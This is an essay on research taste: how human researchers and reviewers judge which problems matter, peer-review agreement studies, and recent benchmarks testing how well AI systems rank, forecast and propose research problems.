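# Human judgement about which research problems matter, and the choices a superhuman AI would make

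## What does it mean to choose a research problem well?

Problem choice is the decision to work on one research question rather than another. Every researcher has to make it, usually with little evidence. There are always more questions to choose from, a serious attempt at one can take years, and researchers often can't tell whether the attempt was worth making until they have tried. Researchers call skill at these decisions research taste, and most of them learn it by watching their teachers. Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer who helped develop a course on the subject, told Stanford Engineering that every discipline has people with good taste in problems, and that the trait is considered rare.

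For most of the history of science, only people needed taste in choosing research problems. That is changing with research agents, AI systems that carry out research steps on their own, such as proposing ideas, running experiments or proving theorems. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that already do much of the work between a first idea and a written paper. As long as people choose these agents' problems, human taste directs the work. Whether it stays valuable once many fast agents set and pursue their own agendas depends partly on what choosing well consists of, and researchers have given rather different answers.

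### Research taste

Machine-learning researcher Chris Olah, in his note *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), describes taste as roughly the ability to pick good problems. Others use the term more broadly. Zhong and colleagues also include judgement about what to read and which methods to try, and Sherburn, in *TasteVal* (2026), includes designing experiments and interpreting their results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term scientific impact. Only this last definition specifies in advance what makes a choice good.

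Research taste, in the wide and more useful sense, is skill at making the open-ended choices in research, above all which problem to work on. It covers two abilities, and a researcher can have one without the other. Strategic taste is skill at choosing a problem, and tactical taste is skill at deciding how to attack it, including which experiment to run next, which odd result to pursue, and when to drop a line of work.

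Choosing problems and designing experiments differ most in how fast anyone can learn them. A researcher may discover within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed, but may not discover for months that a problem was badly chosen. As Olah observes, researchers therefore get only a few pieces of feedback on their choice of problems in a year. Machines face a similar difficulty. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) points out that automated discovery works best where a computer can check the result against a fixed measure, but in most research somebody has to pick a direction before any such measure exists. Sherburn's test of taste gives every model a fixed problem and scores the experiments that follow, so its finding that the best model outdoes human experts applies only to tactical taste.

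### Importance, tractability and fit

A problem's importance is how much solving it would matter, regardless of the chance of success. In *Science and Method* (1908), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré tried to explain what makes a problem important, in reply to Tolstoy. Tolstoy had argued that since nobody can know all the facts, scientists must choose among them, and that moral needs should guide the choice. If scientists chose from mere curiosity, he thought, they might as well count ladybirds. Poincaré agreed that they must choose, but denied that whim and immediate use are the only possible guides. He held that facts can be ranked, and that the most interesting are those "which may serve many times".

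Poincaré argues that researchers should look first for simple facts that are likely to come up again, which is possible because things recur in our world. He contrasts it with a world that has sixty billion chemical elements, all equally common, instead of about sixty. Almost every pebble one picked up there would be made of some unknown substance, and everything one had learned from other pebbles would be useless. Once a rule is secure, researchers learn nothing from further cases that obey it, and should look where it is most likely to fail. Poincaré measured a fact's importance by how much thought it spares. Once someone had worked out and recorded that six times seven is forty-two, nobody needed to count it out again. By this measure, a long calculation that only produces a number has little value, but it is very valuable if it reveals a likeness to a whole class of other problems.

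By this measure, a fact's importance depends on the thinker. Poincaré says that the human mind is weak and would get lost in the world's complexity without such order. It seems to follow that a stronger mind, which would need less of this help, would rank some facts differently.

Tractability is how likely a problem is to yield to a given effort by a given researcher or system. Its classic advocate is Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratories. In his talk *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) recalled asking the chemists at lunch what the important problems of their field were and, after a week or so, which important problems they were working on. Later he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and would not lead to anything important. After that he had to eat at another table. That autumn one of the chemists,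 Dave McCall, told him that the remark had bothered him all summer. McCall went on to run his department and enter the National Academy of Engineering. The story is weak evidence because it concerns only one man, who by his own account had not changed his research.

The more useful part of the talk is Hamming's definition of an important problem as one on which somebody has "a reasonable attack". Nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success at any of them would have brought a Nobel Prize and unlimited money. Hamming doesn't count these as important, because nobody has a reasonable attack on them. His definition makes tractability part of importance, but his own account of how great scientists work shows why we should keep the two separate. He says they keep in mind ten to twenty important problems for which they are still looking for an attack,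 and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. They could not have such a list if a problem needed an attack to be important. If somebody found a way to work on antigravity, the problem would become more tractable but would matter no more than it did before.

Hamming also believed that a researcher can improve a problem by restating it. Tired of solving one computing task after another, he resolved never again to take on an isolated problem except as an example of a broader class. He came to this idea through engineering, but it is very close to Poincaré's preference for facts that can be used many times.

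Fit is the match between a problem and the person or system that takes it on. Uri Alon, a biologist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, discusses fit more than either of the older writers does. *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (Alon, 2009) plots problems on two axes. One is feasibility, for instance how long a project should take, which depends on the researchers' skills and the laboratory's equipment. The other is interest, meaning the expected gain in knowledge. The problems that no other problem beats on both axes form a Pareto front, along which a more interesting problem is always less feasible, and vice versa.

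The best point on the front depends on who is choosing. A new doctoral student needs an easy problem for early encouragement. The head of a new laboratory, who is choosing a field for the next ten years or more, may want a grand challenge that divides into smaller projects. Alon does not let new members of his laboratory commit to a problem in their first three months.

So far fit has meant feasibility, but Alon also calls the interest of a problem "subjective and personal", and suggests asking which problem one would work on if one were the only person on earth. Olah gives a more practical reason to heed such preferences. He says people who force themselves to work on a problem that doesn't excite them are much less effective, even when they believe it is the more important one. Alon also argues that following one's own voice leads to better science, though he bases this on long experience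 of running a laboratory and offers no data. A charity funding a malaria vaccine could reasonably give self-expression less weight than he does.

### A rough formula

Importance, tractability and cost combine into a rule of thumb:

*expected value per unit of effort = importance × chance of success ÷ cost*

Cost may be time, money or computing power, and the chance of success is the chance of succeeding at that cost. Importance and the chance of success are multiplied, so neither can make up for the absence of the other. Antigravity is enormously important, but research on it has a near-zero chance of success at present. A count of the ladybirds in one garden is sure to succeed but hardly matters. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) says that some AI safety proposals are often much more important or tractable than others. When a proposal is ahead on both counts, the two advantages multiply,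 and the choice of problem can matter more than a good deal of skill in carrying out the research.

The chance of solving a problem, and the time and resources it takes, depend on who works on it, while its importance, at least on the face of it, does not. A researcher's fit with a problem therefore mainly affects the first two. Two researchers, or a person and an AI system, can agree entirely about what matters and still be right to choose different problems. Frontier choices are the problems a researcher or system takes up at the edge of what it knows. If an AI system's frontier choices look strange to human experts, it may value different things, or it may find different problems easier.

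The formula is only a sketch. If two problems have the same chance of success, it will never rank the one that is worse on both of Alon's axes higher, but it has no term for a student's morale or a grant that ends in June. It also treats the problem as fixed, whereas Alon says a researcher usually sets out from A towards B, gets lost in what he calls "the cloud", and notices there a new problem, C, that may be better than B. An estimate of the chance of reaching B leaves out the value of finding C. Importance also has no unit. The formula is still useful for pinpointing where two people disagree about a problem.

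### Results wanted for use and results wanted for themselves

Importance comes in two kinds. A problem has instrumental importance when people need its solution for something else, such as a cure, a machine or the proof of another theorem, and final importance when they want the result for its own sake.

In one of Poincaré's examples, an engineer asks a mathematician to solve an equation because a construction has to be ready in a week. The engineer only needs a number, accurate to some margin, so a formula found by trial and error solves the instrumental problem. The mathematician is still dissatisfied and wants to know why the formula works, which is a separate problem that remains open.

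Poincaré thought that scientists study nature because they delight in it, and delight in it because it is beautiful, by which he meant that its parts have an order the intellect can grasp. He also thought that the search for beauty and the search for usefulness lead to the same choices in the long run. He argued that if eighteenth-century scientists had ignored electricity as a curiosity of no practical interest, the twentieth century would have had no telegraph. It is a good example, but he chose it knowing how it had turned out, and his argument leaves out the curiosities that never proved useful.

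Some researchers value solving a problem themselves, apart from the result and its use. Hamming told his audience that "the value is in the struggle more than it is in the result". This matters in practice for AI, because a patient who needs a cure loses nothing if a machine finds it, and somebody who wants to know whether a theorem is true can learn that from a machine too. But a mathematician who wanted to be the one to work it out cannot get that from anybody else, human or machine.

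### Agents with their own agendas

In the scenario considered here, many research agents, working much faster than people, generate their own questions, decide which to pursue, do the work, and use the results to decide what to do next. People may still supply the computers, state broad aims and read the results, but they no longer pick the problems.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, give figures for a population of this kind. Their "superhuman coder" is an AI system that a company could run, on 5% of its computing budget, as thirty times as many agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. Those tasks include implementing experiments but not thinking them up or ranking them. In the forecast's main case, elite human scientists still direct the agents. Their "superhuman AI researcher" runs as the same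 number of agents at the same speed but does the best human researcher's whole job, including choosing experiments, so only this second system fits the scenario. They expected it later because training data for coding is plentiful and code is easier to evaluate than a decision about what to try. In a newer model, AI Futures (2025) also treats automating coding and automating research taste as separate stages.

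*Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes a small version of this scenario, in which about 5,300 agents were given the task of finding a research direction. The experiment tested a letter of advice on how agents can avoid duplicating one another's projects. The formula leaves out one of the letter's points, that a problem another agent has almost finished is worth little to a newcomer, however important it is. When many agents are choosing, the right choice therefore depends on what the others choose.

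A system that is superhuman in the full sense does research better than the best human researchers, including choosing problems. Most tests measure only how well a system solves problems, so superhuman results on them don't show that it is also superhuman at choosing them. *rTaste* (2026) points out that in several other benchmarks, the experimenters give the agent its problem. Hall and Myers (2026) looked at both abilities in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, which compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models did better at designing studies but mostly not at choosing questions. Poincaré believed that machines would never close this gap. He wrote that a machine might work on the crude fact, but "the soul of the fact will always escape it", by which he meant the hidden kinship that makes one fact worth more than another. However, he was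 thinking of devices that calculate and put things in order, and that description fits current research agents poorly.

In terms of the formula, a superhuman solver has a higher chance of success and a lower cost on nearly every problem, while a superhuman chooser ranks the problems better. Ranking them better could mean forecasting more accurately than any person which problems will be solved, at what cost, and how the results will be used. People could check these forecasts against events, and once somebody has said what the research is for, the forecasts would cover instrumental importance too. Ranking better could also mean judging final importance better, which is harder to check because no later event shows that a theorem was worth wanting for its own sake. A system can be better than people at judging final importance only if such questions have right and wrong answers.

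## How good are human researchers at judging which problems matter?

Researchers seldom record why they chose one problem over another, which makes their taste hard to measure. But their reviews of each other's papers and grant applications are recorded, so we can check how far experts agree about what is good and whether the work they rate highly later turns out to be valuable. This evidence about taste is plentiful but indirect, because reviewers weigh rigour and clarity as well as importance.

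### Do experts agree?

In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence were programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had two committees separately review about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. The 2021 NeurIPS chairs repeated the experiment without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%.

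These figures make agreement look higher than it is, because a conference rejects most papers, and two committees will often reject the same one by chance. In 2021, when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, compared with about 77% if decisions were random. Rerunning the reviews would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure was almost the same, but it is based on few papers.

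The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. NeurIPS selects a small share of papers for a talk or a "spotlight". Of the 882 papers, one set of committees recommended 29 for this and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The two sets disagreed only about 8% less often than they would have if each had picked its papers at random.

Some of the disagreement is harmless. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers what had happened, and 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. Another 45% were that their own committee had been right, and 7% that the other committee had. Sometimes one committee had found a mistake that the other had missed. But haste and missed mistakes can't explain everything, because the chairs also asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written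 together, and the co-authors disagreed about a third of the time. NeurIPS is probably not unusual. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and its simulated disagreement rate matches the NeurIPS rate from 2021.

Cortes and Lawrence also modelled each score as the sum of a part that all reviewers of the paper share, a part that reflects how generous the reviewer is in general, and a part that is the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After they removed the differences in generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from the shared part and about half from opinions that the other reviewers did not share.

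The result most relevant to research taste comes from a question on the 2014 form about whether a paper could have a major impact. The two committees' answers had a correlation of only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their average quality scores (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Reviewers seem to agree less about what will matter than about what is well done, although the impact question allowed only two answers, which may lower its correlation somewhat.

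### Do their verdicts predict later value?

Experts can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. To see whether the 2014 reviewers had been right, they looked up seven years later how often other researchers had cited the papers, using citations as a proxy for a paper's value.

Among the 414 accepted papers, quality scores and citations had a correlation of 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than at picking out the best ones. The contrast may be partly statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Still, the most-cited rejected paper had more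 citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers' answers to the question about impact predicted citations slightly better than their quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25, perhaps because reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers.

Grant reviewers come closer to choosing problems, because they judge research before anyone has carried it out. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks applications by percentile, and lower scores are better. Among 137,215 project grants that it funded from 1980 to 2008, those with scores about ten points worse had 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 1% of their year. These figures are adjusted for the applicants' publications, experience and institutions, so reviewers evidently noticed something in the proposals that an applicant's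 record did not show.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) uses the same data but reaches a less favourable conclusion. It covers only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, the range in which the NIH has to make its close decisions, and finds that the scores discriminate poorly between them. Both results can be true because outcomes varied so widely. The average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A difference of 15% is only about 43 citations, which is real on average but very little help in choosing between two good applications. Neither analysis shows what the rejected applicants would have achieved with the money.

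### Novel work and late recognition

If funders asked more reviewers, random errors would partly cancel out, but a bias shared by reviewers would remain. There is some evidence that reviewers have such a bias against unusual ideas.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. In it, 142 researchers scored short proposals on endocrine disease from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research". Each researcher received 15 of the 150 proposals at random, without the applicants' names. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores.

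Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by having a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords and counting how many pairs of those keywords had never appeared together in the literature. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth scored lower. Researchers whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it, probably because they could see more of its flaws. Ranking by the closest experts' scores moved the average proposal by about 32 places out of 150.

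The experiment doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong. Boudreau and colleagues never observed how good the proposals really were, and they admit that very novel research may have worse results on average.

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) followed the citations of 1,056,936 articles from 2001, counting an article as novel if it drew on a combination of earlier work that nobody had made before. Novel papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected and were less likely to be among the most cited in the first years, though recognition came later. According to a summary of the study by the think tank Bruegel, *Bias against novelty in science*, highly novel papers "deliver high gains to science". The results fit the view that reviewers underrate novelty, but they come from published articles, whereas Boudreau and colleagues studied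 proposals in a single area of medicine.

Some papers take much longer to be recognised. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched 22 million papers for "sleeping beauties", which are rarely cited for years and then suddenly cited often. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year. For every year in between, they divided the gap between the line and the actual count by that count (or by one, if there were no citations), then added up the results to get a score. A paper scores high if it has few citations for a long time and then an abrupt rise. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis began to climb steeply in 2002. Citations of the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen asked whether quantum mechanics is complete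 did so in 1994.

How common such papers are depends on where one draws the line. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* cites an earlier count of 1.3 papers in 10,000 that researchers neglected at first and cited heavily later. Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of delays, with no natural gap between sleeping beauties and other papers. But the great majority of papers have low scores for delayed recognition, so extreme cases are rare on either account.

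Not every sleeping beauty should count as a failure of judgement, because a reviewer may correctly judge a result's value to their own field without being able to predict its value to another. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small social group went almost unnoticed for about 30 years. It became important in network science because Girvan and Newman used the group as a test case for methods that find communities in networks. No reviewer in 1977 could reasonably have foreseen that. Of the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

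### Which theorems mathematicians single out

Reviews also depend on how carefully somebody read a paper. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, looked for better evidence of interestingness in mathematics, meaning the quality that makes a result worth attention to a particular person or community. The study's main source is Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every proof. Mathlib holds 237,115 theorems written by hand, and mathematicians draw attention to only a few of them. Gangloff treats these choices as revealed preferences, which show what people value through what they do rather than what they say in a survey.

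Three groups make such choices. Contributors list the main results at the top of a file, curators keep lists of notable theorems, such as a well-known list of 100, and the wider community gives some theorems names, such as Fermat's little theorem. Gangloff describes every theorem by a set of measurable features, including the length of its statement, the length of its proof relative to the statement, how long a chain of earlier results it rests on, and how many branches of mathematics the proof uses. Each group has a weight for each feature, and the weighted sum is the theorem's value to that group. Gangloff then splits the weights:

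*a group's weights = shared weights + the group's own deviation*

If every group favours theorems with a long proof and a short statement, that preference is part of the shared weights. A preference held only by the curators, for example for explicit assumptions, would count as subjective, as part of their deviation from those weights.

To test a set of weights, take one theorem that a group singled out and one that it didn't, from the same branch of mathematics. The probability that the weights rank the chosen theorem higher is called the AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gangloff can then work out how much of a group's predictable preference survives when the shared weights replace its own:

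*share kept = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) ÷ (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)*

| How mathematicians single out theorems | AUROC, own weights | AUROC, shared weights | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing them as a file's main results | 0.783 | 0.758 | 91% |
| Putting them on curated lists | 0.833 | 0.829 | 99% |
| Giving them a name | 0.830 | 0.822 | 98% |

The shared weights give higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, rest on a deep chain of results and draw on several branches of mathematics. Separate weights for each branch, such as algebra or probability, predicted no better than the shared ones. Individual authors also have stable tastes of their own, but these differences are small compared with what the authors share.

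Despite these percentages, the groups mostly choose different theorems. For any two groups, only 3% to 10% of the theorems that either singled out were singled out by both. People can have very similar general preferences and still disagree about most particular cases. The share kept covers only the part of a group's choices that the features can predict, and leaves out noise and anything the features miss. Cortes and Lawrence's estimate that half of a review score is personal opinion includes both, so it does not conflict with Gangloff's result.

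Gangloff also had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate theorems from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark, with their names hidden. When it was given the proofs, it did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better by 0.045 on the curated lists. Gangloff's explanation is that the model has learned which results mathematicians teach and survey, information that isn't in a theorem or its proof. The model dates from 2024, so a current one might well do better.

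The study is less informative about choosing problems. It covers theorems that are already proved, and much of its predictive power comes from the proof, which nobody has when deciding what to work on. In a second collection of 20,144 research papers, features of the statement alone predicted which results appeared in the introduction barely better than chance (AUROC 0.529). New definitions are even harder to judge in advance, because mathematicians value them mainly for how much others later use them.

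### Agreement within one culture

Mathematicians may agree about which theorems matter because some really are more important than others, or because they learned what to value from the same teachers and textbooks. Both explanations predict this agreement, so we can't use it to decide between them. Gangloff calls it evidence only of intersubjectivity. The same caution applies to Cortes and Lawrence, who call the shared part of a review score "objective quality", although their model shows only that reviewers share it.

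Comparing communities with less in common shows that some preferences extend beyond one community and others don't. Gangloff applied Mathlib's shared weights to Metamath and HOL Light, two libraries built by other people on different logical foundations. For Metamath's version of the list of 100 theorems, the weights did almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself, with an AUROC of 0.769 against 0.778. For theorems whose names don't refer to a person, such as the commutative law, they did worse than guessing, at 0.416.

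But the people who built these libraries had learned much the same mathematics, and Gangloff could only study the choices of human mathematicians from roughly the present day. The language model learned from what people wrote, so its judgements aren't independent of theirs either. So this kind of evidence can't settle whether importance is objective.

### How high is the bar for AI?

An AI system would not have to do very well to match ordinary reviewers. Two NeurIPS committees' scores had a correlation of 0.55, so a system whose scores agreed with a committee's that closely would predict its verdict as well as a second committee would. It could not do much better, because if the committees' errors are independent, even a perfect estimate of what their scores have in common would have a correlation of only about 0.74 (the square root of 0.55) with one committee's scores. Matching reviewers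 at predicting impact would take even less accuracy, since their guesses about impact had a correlation of just 0.16 with later citations. However, a system that only imitated reviewers would probably also undervalue the most novel proposals.

Matching the best human researchers could be much harder, and none of these studies shows how much harder. Reviewers judge other people's work, often in a few hours, and have little to lose if they are wrong. The great scientists Hamming described instead wait until they see a way to attack an important problem, and nobody has measured how often such scientists choose well.

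## How well do AI systems judge and choose research problems today?

A system could match an ordinary reviewer without judging very accurately. The leading AI companies still seem to leave the choice of research problems to people. *rTaste* cites a 2026 risk assessment of agents inside four of these companies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

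Researchers have tested AI systems on picking the better of two research proposals or papers, and on proposing research of their own. How well the systems judge depends heavily on what counts as the right answer. Most models do no better than guessing at predicting which proposal experts prefer, but the best can pick the more cited of two papers more than 80% of the time. The ideas that models propose vary less than those in human papers, and reviewers think they are less likely to work.

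### Predicting what experts prefer

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark, TASTE, from proposals for research on AI safety, a field where there is often no measurement that can show which of two projects is better. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have motivated these proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals to answer such questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

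Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Baig and colleagues then took only the preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion, and compared them with those of the two researchers in the other discussion. Agreement rose to 68%. Averaging the two partners' original scores did not raise agreement, so the conversations probably improved the researchers' judgement, although the sample is small.

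The transcripts suggest why. Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily correct. In 23%, the two had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, which discussion may not resolve.

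Baig and colleagues limited the benchmark itself to pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher 77% of the time. The estimate is rough because, for many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they combined one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible, agreement was 83%.

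None of the 19 models tested came close. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 is narrowly better than guessing and the order of the other models means very little. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although they were among the strongest models at general agentic tasks. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

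Some of the models' mistakes have nothing to do with taste. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. This problem is common, and *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests 14 models on 502 two-choice questions about research and engineering, counts an answer as correct only if the model gives it in both orders. Models also gave too much weight to the question a proposal was meant to answer, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 chose correctly 69% of the time when the two proposals came from different questions, but only 31% when they came from the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. There are only 18 such pairs, but the result suggests that developers could close part of the gap without teaching a model anything about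 research.

Baig and colleagues asked five models separately which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. The models' judgements of importance closely matched their own overall preferences (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83) but had almost no relation to the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). By contrast, researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated more novel (0.36 to 0.51). So the models could tell which proposal was newer, but novelty had little effect on their own preferences. Language models' reviews of finished papers similarly concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do, according to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026).

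### Predicting citations

Language models do much better when citation counts determine the right answer. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes Scientific Judge, a model trained on 720,341 pairs of papers drawn from 2.1 million published through 2024. The papers in each pair come from the same field and period, and one has significantly more citations than the other. For each pair, the model makes several attempts, each time reading the two titles and abstracts, writing out its reasoning and picking a paper. Picking the more cited paper earns a reward of 1, and picking the other earns 0. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average for that pair more likely.

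The test counts a pick as correct only if the model makes it in both orders, so a model that guessed each time would score 25%. Training raised the score of the best version of Scientific Judge, built on the open model Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%. That version scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the period its training data covered. Versions trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. The training also carried over to other measures of success. For example, the best version picked the paper with better review scores at the machine-learning conference ICLR 88.5% of the time.

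To check whether Scientific Judge had merely learned to recognise famous authors and fashionable topics, its developers had it compare papers by the same academic, and papers on closely related topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points. But GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test without any special training, so a strong general model could evidently already do most of what Scientific Judge learned to do.

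These results don't show that the models judge research better than people do. Reviewers have to rank papers of similar quality, while Scientific Judge compared only pairs of papers with a clear difference in citations. Its input also included the abstracts of finished papers, which usually report results that someone choosing a problem doesn't have yet.

Citations are also an incomplete measure of value. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* defines a paper's impact as the total number of citations it can be expected to receive over all time, but it could only use the citations received so far, which for papers from 2025 means a year or two's worth. A judge trained on such counts will learn to give low scores to sleeping beauties, papers that are cited little for years and heavily later, and to favour work that many people can use soon over work that only a few can use, however much those few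 gain from it.

Other tests base the right answer even more closely on bibliographic data. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) scores papers in six disciplines on an index computed from such data, and asks ten models to judge them. Models generally did better when they had tools for looking up bibliometric information. One would expect this, since the right answers come from the same kind of information, but an idea that has not yet become a paper has no citations to look up.

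### Predicting which idea will work

A third way to test models' judgement is to compare it with experimental results, rather than with reviewers' opinions or popularity. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can predict which of two competing ideas, such as two methods of getting a chatbot to break its rules, will do better on a set of benchmarks. Its hypothesis is that models should be better at this than experts, because they can read far more papers. But o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the best models at the time, did no better than guessing, even when they could search the literature. The paper attributes this to the way people used the models rather than to the models themselves, and its remedy is a system built for the task.

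*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) follows the same approach with much smaller models. Its training pairs come from public leaderboards, which record different methods' scores on the same benchmark. It reports that a trained model with 8 billion parameters can reliably predict which of two methods scores higher.

This ability would help any laboratory that has more ideas than computing power to test them. It is only tactical taste, however, because somebody has already chosen the goal and the benchmark. A model could predict every winner on a leaderboard without being able to judge whether the benchmark was worth working on.

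### Proposing research that people go on to do

An AI system that sets its own research agenda has to think of problems as well as rank them. To test how well AI agents think of problems, Zhong and colleagues let them search literature published up to the end of 2025, and nothing later, in four areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (AI systems that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with papers that human researchers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

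Zhong and colleagues compared the proposals with human papers by their citations and their ideas. For citations, they measured how much each proposal's reference list overlapped with that of the most similar human paper, and how much each human paper's list overlapped with that of the most similar proposal. For ideas, a language model summarised each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model checked how many of these five a human paper shared with the most similar proposals, and rare matches, such as a shared research plan, counted for more. Human researchers don't often have the same idea either, so Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with one another and used the result as the human baseline.

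On average, the agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. Telling them which topics were popular, or letting them read each other's proposals, made little difference. Each group of agents wrote only 300 proposals, while the largest area had more than 5,000 papers, which put the agents at a disadvantage. But when Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, the scores rose only slightly.

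Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents are better at finding the directions a field will pursue than at turning them into concrete approaches. Their results on automated research give this some support, since the best-informed agents covered nearly all the tasks and methods that people worked on, but only about half of the combinations. But the agents also missed most of the problems. In the same area, 19% of human papers shared their problem with another human paper, while only 2% to 3% shared it with a proposal by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The small number of proposals explains part of the gap, but the gap is too large to support the view that agents can already identify what to work on.

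Zhong and colleagues examined whether proposals that match no human paper might be good ideas that everybody overlooked. They gave 11 experienced reviewers 192 documents, half proposals and half human papers, without saying which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was small for presentation (58 against 63) and large for the chance of success (50 against 71). Reviewers rated the chance of success at 47 for proposals that matched no human paper and 54 for those that matched one.

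Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the unmatched proposals are weaker rather than overlooked. That is the most natural reading, but the review has two weaknesses. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, so for most proposals the review was not really blind. And for every human paper, somebody had already carried out the idea and found the results good enough to write up, whereas none of the proposals had been tested this way.

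The six models in the study were mostly small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and their results differed a good deal. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas but had by far the worst ratings, 22.5 overall, so a model's ideas can evidently resemble those of human researchers and still be poor.

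### Variety and new questions

In a larger study, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) examined how widely AI-generated ideas spread across a field. They analysed 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from cryo-electron microscopy to offshore wind power. They gave each agent five related papers as a starting point and asked for a new idea. The agents ran on four small open language models and GPT-5.4, and most of the agents could also search for other papers from the same period.

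Tang and Yang converted each idea and paper into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to measure the distance between any two. They compared the AI ideas with human papers on four measures. Breadth is the average distance between ideas in the same area. Distance from the start is how far an idea is from the five original papers, and for this measure they compared the AI ideas with later human papers that cite at least one of the five. Frontier coverage is the share of the next year's most common keywords that the ideas mention. Likely impact is the average citation score of the 20 human papers closest to an idea, since the ideas have no citations.

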